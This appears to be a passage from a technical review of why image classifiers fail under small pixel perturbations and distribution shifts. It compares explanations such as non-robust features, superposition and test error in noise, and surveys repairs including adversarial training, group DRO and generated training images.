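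Having many spare directions can't be the whole explanation either. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that compressing images to fewer dimensions before training doesn't make networks robust in practice. They suggest that the problem is slow learning. They use "on-manifold" for directions in which the data vary a lot and "off-manifold" for directions in which the data vary little.

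Their example is a classifier for birds and insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies much less but separates the two groups completely. The best classifier would therefore rely heavily on the beak. Gradient descent learns to use wing length quickly and the beak slowly, because the step size has to be small enough for the direction with the most variation.

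Suppose the loss is quadratic and the variance is 10,000 times larger in one direction than in the other. A step size that removes all the error in the high-variance direction in one step removes only 0.01% of the remaining error in the other direction per step, so halving that error takes about 6,900 steps. During that time, the boundary may already separate all the data but pass very close to some of it. In one of the paper's small simulations, accuracy was 100% on training and test data after 100 passes through the data, but the boundary kept moving away from the points long afterwards.

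Haldar and colleagues prove their results for logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, so the results may not fully apply to deep networks. In their experiments, robustness improved greatly with much longer training, or with optimisation methods that adjust the step to the curvature in each direction. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, reduced the benefit. On their view, the network relies too little on a dependable feature, whereas Ilyas and colleagues think it relies too much on fragile ones.

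### How much of pixel space does a class fill?

Salvatore and colleagues study the open directions by measuring how widely spread the images are that a network confidently assigns to a class. They found near-total spread on CIFAR-10 and also at higher resolution. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a class. For CLIP it was above 135,000, whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of meaningless letters.

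They argue that a set with so many dimensions must come close to every image. To illustrate this, they calculate the average squared distance from a random point to a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, inside a pixel space with D:

(D − d)/6 + (the squared distance by which the point falls outside the ellipsoid's edges)

With D = 3,072, the total squared distance is around 500 when d is small and around 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. Even a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and a pixel attack with ε = 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.7. The ellipsoid alone therefore doesn't account for adversarial examples.

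Measurements on real networks fit the argument better. The squared distance from random static to the confident region was about 600 for the networks with the lowest ratios and fell towards zero as the ratio rose. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern.

This explanation is close to circular, though, because a high ratio is largely another sign of the same vulnerability. A better test would be to train a network specifically to lower the ratio and then check whether its robustness improved, but none of the 18 networks in the study was trained this way. One result does suggest that the ratio captures something meaningful. In one of the most robust networks, searches that started from static produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and these classes had ratios of only 80 to 140.

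A network may be vulnerable even without training data. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied two-class image classifiers with random, untrained weights. They proved that, with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step changes the network's answer. For typical inputs, the step's size is a constant times the input's length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values (√d is about 55 for CIFAR-10).

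The reason is much the same as in the earlier example with 10,000 noise features. Many small changes add up when an attacker aligns them. The theorem assumes smooth activations, a fixed number of layers, and layers that don't widen too much. It shows that neither missing scenes nor predictive patterns are necessary for this weakness. But untrained networks aren't accurate to begin with, and training could in principle remove the weakness, so the theorem doesn't explain why trained networks still have it.

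### Features that share neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how networks store what they have learned. A layer with n neurons (units that each output one number) can represent more than n features if each feature is a direction across many neurons and only a few features are active at once. This arrangement is called superposition. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If an attacker activates feature i by δᵢ, and its direction overlaps with that of a target feature by εᵢ, the target changes by:

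δ₁ε₁ + δ₂ε₂ + … + δₘεₘ

Suppose 400 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, and each is active at a strength of 0.1. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical total is 0.1. If an attacker lines up the signs, the total is 2. Training on ordinary images teaches the network to ignore interference of size 0.1, but not interference of size 2.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks stored more of them and were generally more vulnerable. The main exception was a temporary drop in vulnerability when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per neuron. So in these networks, changing either superposition or robustness affects the other.

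The evidence from a real network is less direct, because no one can yet set the amount of superposition in ResNet18. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity more accurately for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. But adversarial training might also simplify the activity in some other way, for example by confining it to fewer directions. They also found that a multi-step attack raised the number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351. We would expect this if attacks exploit interference, but it could also be a side effect of an unusual input.

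### Errors on noisy images

The explanation closest to the original account treats pixel vulnerability as a consequence of ordinary test errors on noisy images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then:

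−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, from the original, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than that. Most of the random noise runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect, whereas an attacker moves the image straight towards the boundary.

The formula also implies that a linear classifier whose nearest error is at a distance of 1 could misclassify only about one in 10²³ noisy copies at the same noise level.

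Ford and colleagues found that neural networks behave similarly to linear models, even though they aren't linear. For each test image, they measured the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used projected gradient descent to find a nearby error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to what a linear model would predict from the noise level for most images. The adversarially trained network departed most from this prediction, and its errors were further away than predicted.

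They also apply a theorem that uses the same formula to put an upper limit on the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error, for any classifier. This is the sphere argument by Gilmer and colleagues applied to a distribution that researchers know exactly, because they add the noise themselves. But the theorem covers noisy images, so it doesn't imply that errors lie close to a clean photograph. The adversarially trained MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues is one such exception, since it resisted small attacks without getting better at noisy digits.

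If the two kinds of error have a common cause, a defence that works against attacks should also help with noise. Adversarial training helped with both on CIFAR-10. Several published defences that had turned out not to work against attacks also failed to help with noise. But the connection doesn't extend to every realistic change. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on images with severely altered contrast.

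A standard network's training set contains no noisy images, so such images are a distribution shift for it. Once the training set includes them, the remaining mistakes are ordinary generalisation errors, and there can be many. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on test images with the same noise. The account's first claim therefore still applies if the distribution is wide enough to include noisy images. The second claim fits less well, because adding unusual scenes to the training set would not supply the missing noise.

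### Three facts to explain

Any explanation of why tiny pixel changes cause failures has to fit three observations: the vulnerability barely depends on clean test error, the same perturbation can fool several networks, and robust accuracy remains well below clean accuracy. The table compares the explanations on each observation.

| Explanation | Little dependence on test error | Transfer between networks | Robust accuracy trails clean accuracy |
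|---|---|---|---|
| On-manifold errors or missing scenes | Conflicts with it | Possible if networks have the same gaps | Gives no clear reason |
| Non-robust features | Fits: fragile patterns raise clean accuracy | Fits: networks learn the same patterns | Fits: giving up useful patterns costs accuracy |
| Dimpled manifold | Fits: clean images don't test other directions | Left open | Fits: deeper dimples are harder to learn |
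| On-manifold inseparability | Fits: an accurate boundary can still be too close | Possible if networks learn the same directions slowly | Fits only while training is incomplete |
| Excess dimension | Fits: accurate networks can have very high ratios | Doesn't explain why one perturbation fools several networks | Fits: robust networks still have high ratios |
| Superposition | Fits: rare interference hardly affects clean images | Possible if networks store features similarly | Fits: less sharing leaves less capacity |
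| Errors in noise | Fits: clean and noisy errors can differ | Possible if networks make similar errors in noise | Fits: noise errors are hard to remove |

The first fact is strong evidence against the direct version of the account, but it does little to distinguish between the alternatives. Besides the results by Stutz and colleagues, Salvatore and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and an ImageNet network with 76.52%, both with 0% robust accuracy. Those two figures are weak evidence on their own because of the ceiling effect described earlier.

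The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is more informative. Non-robust features explain it most directly, since networks trained on the same kind of data should find the same predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images relabelled with the help of a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that attacks on ResNet-50 fooled most often. With only five designs, a general similarity to ResNet-50 could also produce this correlation. The finding that a new network learns nothing from perturbations that don't transfer is stronger support.

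How well attacks transfer also depends on how similar the networks are. At the usual cap, nearly all the attacks that Crawford and colleagues studied affected networks that differed only in their starting weights. But in the experiments by Collins and colleagues, a pixel attack on ResNet-50 hardly raised the error of other ImageNet classifiers. Different designs probably learn partly different fragile patterns, or combine them in different ways. If all networks relied on the same patterns, attacks should transfer better between designs.

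On the third fact, robustness has improved a great deal since the network by Mądry and colleagues, but models are still less accurate under attack than on clean images. In the comparison by Bunzel, the gap is about 18 percentage points for the best CIFAR-10 model and about 17 for the best ImageNet model. Average models do much worse. Across 98 CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024, mean accuracy was 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under attack. For 30 ImageNet models, the figures were 73.12% and 46.69%, with a cap on pixel changes half as large.

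It is less clear that robustness has to reduce accuracy on clean images. In Bunzel's comparison, only two robust models did better on clean images than ordinary networks of a matching design, both by about 0.4 points. Such small margins could come from better training methods or extra data. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple dataset on which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. A persistent gap in clean accuracy could therefore mean that useful patterns in photographs are inherently fragile, or only that current training methods fail to find the better solution.

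## Does filling the gaps in the training data remove the errors?

If missing combinations cause on-manifold errors, adding those combinations to the training set should remove the errors. Because almost any extra data helps a classifier a little, experiments should also check that the added combinations remove more errors than the same number of ordinary images would. Few repair experiments make this comparison. For example, the driving networks that improved after training on snowy streets had also gained images from the same camera and streets as the test images.

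Training on new images to fill a gap may also help in conditions that those images don't show. This is useful in practice, but it makes the cause of the errors harder to identify, since filling a gap should mainly help in the conditions that were missing.

### On-manifold adversarial training

On-manifold adversarial training shows the network the most harmful images that a generator can produce close to each training image. Stutz and colleagues choose the weights w that solve:

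minimise over w: Σₙ max L(f(dec(zₙ + ζ); w), yₙ), where the maximum is over ζ with |ζᵢ| ≤ η for every i

Here zₙ is the latent code of the n-th training image and yₙ is its label. The method is regular adversarial training with the latent attack in place of the pixel attack.

On FONTS, with the true letter-drawing program as the generator, training on the examples found by the search lowered test error considerably, especially when there were few training images. A few hundred images leave most combinations of font, slant and rotation uncovered, and the search supplies combinations the network currently gets wrong. The gain is therefore evidence that a shortage of data caused some of the errors. Dataset bias can't explain the gain, because the program gives every letter and every rotation an equal chance. Part of the gain also comes from the program itself, which contains information about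 possible letters that a small training set lacks.

The benefit depends on the generator. With a learned generator, it persisted on FONTS and was smaller but still substantial on EMNIST. It faded on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the generators matched the data less well.

When researchers already know some changes that preserve the label, they can do without a learned generator. Stutz and colleagues let the attacker shift, shear, resize and rotate each image, using six numbers t:

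minimise over w: Σₙ max L(f(T(xₙ; t); w), yₙ), where the maximum is over t with |tᵢ| ≤ η for every i

T(xₙ; t) is the transformed image. On FONTS, this training is the same as on-manifold training, because the program draws letters with exactly these transformations. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it restored the gain lost with the learned generators and beat a baseline that applied the transformations at random. Both methods train on altered copies of the same images, so the advantage must come from which copies they use.

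This doesn't conflict with Madan and colleagues' finding that retraining failed, because they added one fixed batch of errors to the training data and measured attack success rather than test error.

Regular adversarial training, by contrast, needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images on FONTS to match the accuracy of ordinary training. Stutz and colleagues think this is because the network has to learn seemingly random noise patterns as well as the letters. Their result suggests that more data can make up for the loss of clean accuracy, at least for computer-drawn letters. This may not hold for photographs, since Tsipras and colleagues saw the loss grow as they added images.

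### Latent, pixel and combined training

Lin and colleagues tested both kinds of adversarial training on OM-ImageNet, their collection of photographs redrawn by StyleGAN. To redraw a photograph x, they searched for the code z that minimised:

LPIPS(dec(z), x) + |dec(z) − x|₁

The second term adds up the differences between pixel values. LPIPS compares the features that a trained network computes from the two pictures, and this comparison tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences. Every image in the collection came with a known code.

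Their combined method, dual manifold adversarial training, adds the largest loss from a pixel attack on each image to the largest loss from a latent attack, then minimises the total. The cap was 4/255 for pixel attacks and 0.02 for latent attacks. The table gives test-set accuracy. The last column is for the original photographs, which the networks had not trained on and which probably lie off StyleGAN's manifold.

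| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack | Fog attack | Snow attack | Original photographs, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0.03% | 0.06% | 67.21% |
| Pixel | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% | 19.76% | 46.39% | 71.08% |
| Latent, one step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% | 11.12% | 13.82% | 79.15% |
| Latent, five steps | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% | 22.39% | 28.38% | 73.88% |
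| Combined | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% | 31.78% | 51.19% | 74.72% |

Latent training with a one-step attack removed about a quarter of the errors on unattacked images. StyleGAN had learned from the classifier's training photographs, so it could recombine their contents but not add new scenes. The gain seems to come from using the existing images better, so it is weak evidence on whether missing scenes caused the errors. A control with random changes to the latent code would have shown how much the attack's search contributed.

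The two latent rows are also evidence against the idea that on-manifold robustness is "nothing different than generalization", because training on the stronger, five-step attack made the network more robust to latent attacks but less accurate on unattacked images.

None of these networks had trained on the fog or snow attacks, so the combined method carries over to unseen changes. But these attacks add artificial fog or snow in whatever pattern harms the classifier most, and real snow could easily give a different result. Pixel training alone protected much better against the snow attack than latent training did, which suggests that resistance to pixel-level changes matters at least as much here as experience with varied scenes.

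Latent training also had an advantage on the original photographs, where Lin and colleagues found that its one-step version lost less than two percentage points, compared with 7.5 for ordinary training.

### Rare colours

Researchers can test the effect of bias more directly by creating it themselves. In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) coloured the MNIST training digits so that colour correlated with class, then coloured the test digits at random. This made colour a spurious cue and left many pairings of digit and colour rare in the training data.

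StyleGAN stores coarse features, such as shape, separately from fine ones, such as colour, so the repair can give a 5 the colour of another digit and keep its label. Random mixing picks the new colour by chance, while adversarial mixing searches for the colour that most increases the classifier's loss.

In the most demanding version, all digits were red, green or blue and the classifier was linear. Gowal and colleagues then also biased the generator by training it mostly on red digits. Random mixing gave 88.55% accuracy with an unbiased generator, 83.18% when 99% of the generator's training digits were red, and 53.56% when 99.9% were. Adversarial mixing gave about 85% in all three cases.

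Random mixing supplies rare colours only as often as the generator produces them, which was probably about once in a thousand pictures in the last case. Accuracy fell as that share fell, although the method was otherwise the same. This is good evidence that the missing colours caused the errors, because a general benefit from extra images wouldn't depend so strongly on their colour. Adversarial mixing searches for the rare colours instead, which works as long as the generator can produce them at all.

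The effect was much weaker with a convolutional network and a full range of colours. Even the most biased generator then reduced the accuracy of random mixing only from 99.11% to 97.63%. Gowal and colleagues point out that every colour in this version mixes red, green and blue, so the network can learn about unfamiliar colours from familiar ones.

Gowal and colleagues also tried adversarial mixing on CelebA without adding any bias. It raised the accuracy of a smile detector from 90.22% to 92.29%, which removes about a fifth of the errors, while random mixing reached 90.36%. They suspect that adversarial mixing helped because CelebA's training and test images differ slightly in style. They didn't measure such a difference, though, and training on hard examples might help even without one.

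### Giving rare images more weight

Sometimes the rare combination is in the training set but has little influence. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset called Waterbirds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

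A ResNet-50 with ordinary training labelled every training image correctly, including those 56. On test images it was 97.3% accurate overall but only 60.0% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background.

One remedy is to sample every group equally often during training. Another, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), changes the quantity that training lowers from the average loss to the loss of the worst group:

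minimise over w: max over groups g of (average loss on g)

Both methods are less effective when a large network already fits every training image. No group then has any loss left to reduce, so changing the groups' weights makes little difference. On CelebA, where the rare group was blond men, group DRO with standard settings left worst-group accuracy at 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited how closely the network could fit the training set, either by penalising large network weights more strongly or by stopping training early.

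With each method tuned, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Average accuracy fell by two to three and a half percentage points.

The training images were the same in every case, so a lack of images can't explain most of the errors on the rare groups. The network had apparently relied on the background because doing so added little to its average error. This supports the account's claim about spurious cues more than its claim about scarcity. Scarcity still had an effect, though. In one Waterbirds network trained with group DRO, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group.

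Sagawa and colleagues also started from networks pretrained on other images, which probably helped the networks learn more from 56 examples. The method requires a group label for each training image, and it can't help with a combination that has no images.

### Learned snow and fog

In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) generate images of conditions missing from the classifier's training data. They train a network G on unlabelled pictures from two conditions, such as clear weather and snow. G turns a clear-weather picture x into a picture G(x, δ) of the same scene in snow, where δ is a few numbers that control the snow. The classifier then trains on the generated pictures with the labels of the originals.

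One version of the method trains on several randomly chosen values of δ, another keeps only the most harmful of them, and a third uses gradients to search for a harmful value. The two random versions usually did better than the gradient search. This differs from what Gowal and colleagues found with their biased generator, perhaps because a search is most useful when harmful variations are rare.

The table compares ordinary training with the best result from these methods. The traffic signs come from CURE-TSR, a dataset with severity levels for each weather condition.

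| Test images | What G learned from | Ordinary training | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs in snow | Signs in clear weather and snow | 52.0% | 74.5% |
| Traffic signs in snow | ImageNet pictures with artificial snow | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Traffic signs in the heaviest snow | Signs in clear weather and light snow | 60.9% | 70.7% |
| ImageNet, raised brightness and snow | Each change separately | 53.3% | 58.3% |
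| ImageNet, lowered contrast and fog | Each change separately | 8.4% | 23.2% |

In the first two rows, snow from the right dataset helped more than twice as much as snow from another dataset. If the benefit came only from more varied images, the source of the snow should matter less.

A further experiment supports this reading. Robey and colleagues saved eight copies of a generator at different stages of its training and used each one to train classifiers on photographs of house numbers. The earliest copy produced random noise and gave no real advantage over ordinary training. The benefit grew as the generator's pictures became more realistic. The classifiers were trained by the same procedure with all eight copies, so the extra training steps alone can't have produced the gain.

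The heavy-snow result shows that filling gaps in the training data can also reduce errors in conditions that the added data didn't cover. Ordinary training had an advantage in this comparison because it used labelled pictures of signs in light snow, while Robey and colleagues used those pictures without labels. The difference was only 1.5 points in moderate snow, so the generated images helped most in conditions far from the training data.

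The last two rows come closest to testing rare combinations. Robey and colleagues applied one generator to the output of another, which let them train a classifier on images with both changes although no real training image contained both. Accuracy improved by 5 to 36 points on all five pairs they tried. But they didn't test a classifier trained on each change separately. It might have handled the pairs just as well, which would mean the combination itself wasn't the problem. The snow and fog in these ImageNet tests are also artificial.

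Adding general variety to the training data may sometimes work as well as adding the missing condition. In a test on 50 ImageNet classes, training on generated fog raised accuracy in fog from 8.7% to 24.6%, while AugMix, which distorts training images in a range of simple ways, reached 29.1%. But AugMix scored about 1% or less on three other conditions, below the 2% expected from guessing, so the comparison may be unreliable.

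### Generating images for weak groups

Newer repairs use text-to-image models, which can generate a scene from a description without separate training for a particular kind of weather. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) adds Stable Diffusion images to the sparsely covered parts of a dataset and keeps them as close to the original images as possible. It reports better results than methods that only change the training objective, which suggests new images can add something that reweighting can't. However, Stable Diffusion was trained on a far larger collection, so its images bring in outside knowledge as well as filling gaps.

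*Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids outside knowledge by using one diffusion model both to generate training pictures and to classify them. The model classifies a picture by checking which class description best helps it remove added noise. The researchers had the model generate pictures of groups it tends to neglect, then trained it on them. Overall performance improved on five benchmarks without any new photographs. As with Waterbirds, much of the necessary information was already there but had too little influence.

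Filling the gaps with generated images is harder when the generator has the same gaps as the classifier. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) calls this the imbalanced generator problem. In its training set of chest X-rays, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race have only 47 to 92 images each, from 26 to 48 patients. Combinations that also include a rare disease often have no images.

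### More data or different data?

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran the largest test of repairs on unaltered photographs, reported in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some were synthetic, such as added noise or simulated fog, and others used new photographs or video frames.

A more accurate model usually does better on every test set, so Taori and colleagues measured what they call effective robustness:

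effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test set − accuracy expected from the model's ImageNet score

The expected accuracy was estimated from 78 models with standard training. If the estimate for a model that scores 80% on ImageNet is 70% on the new photographs, and the model actually scores 73% on them, its effective robustness is 3 percentage points.

Robustness to synthetic changes hardly carried over to natural ones. Effective robustness on the newer test set ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions, and of −0.05 with robustness to pixel attacks. This is a reason for caution about results with artificial snow and fog, including those of Robey and colleagues, although an average over many corruptions could hide a few for which robustness does transfer.

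Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but its benefits were small and inconsistent. The best such models gained one or two points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. One network trained on 300 million images gained nothing, while another trained on the same images gained 1.1 points. More data alone wasn't enough, and Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness on real data would probably require new algorithms.

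Later results gave more support to adding data. According to *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), two studies from 2021 showed that models can match human robustness to such shifts if they have enough training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) investigated why CLIP is unusually robust. It ruled out training set size, the use of captions and the loss function as the main causes, but found that changing where the training images came from had a large effect.

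*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* comes closest to a test that holds the amount of training data fixed. The researchers trained CLIP on 57 million images that a strict filter had identified as natural photographs. They then replaced 13 million of these with renditions, such as paintings and sketches, and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy on renditions rose from 17.81% to 40.78%, while accuracy on photographs fell by less than one percentage point. Since the number of images stayed the same, the gain must come from what the new images showed.

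In the study by Taori and colleagues, extra data helped most on a test set of renditions, with gains of up to 29.1 points of effective robustness. This may be because large web collections usually contain such images already.

Adding photographs was a poor substitute for adding renditions. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on photographs were consistently about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as models trained on an ordinary web sample of the same size. Photographs still helped indirectly, because models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

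So for renditions, missing images clearly caused much of the failure. But the experiment removed nearly all examples of a visual style and then made that style almost a quarter of the training set. A bus on a snowy night is a rare combination of familiar things, and a model may need fewer new images to learn it, or may gain less from them. A similar swap using snowy nights instead of paintings would test the account much more directly.
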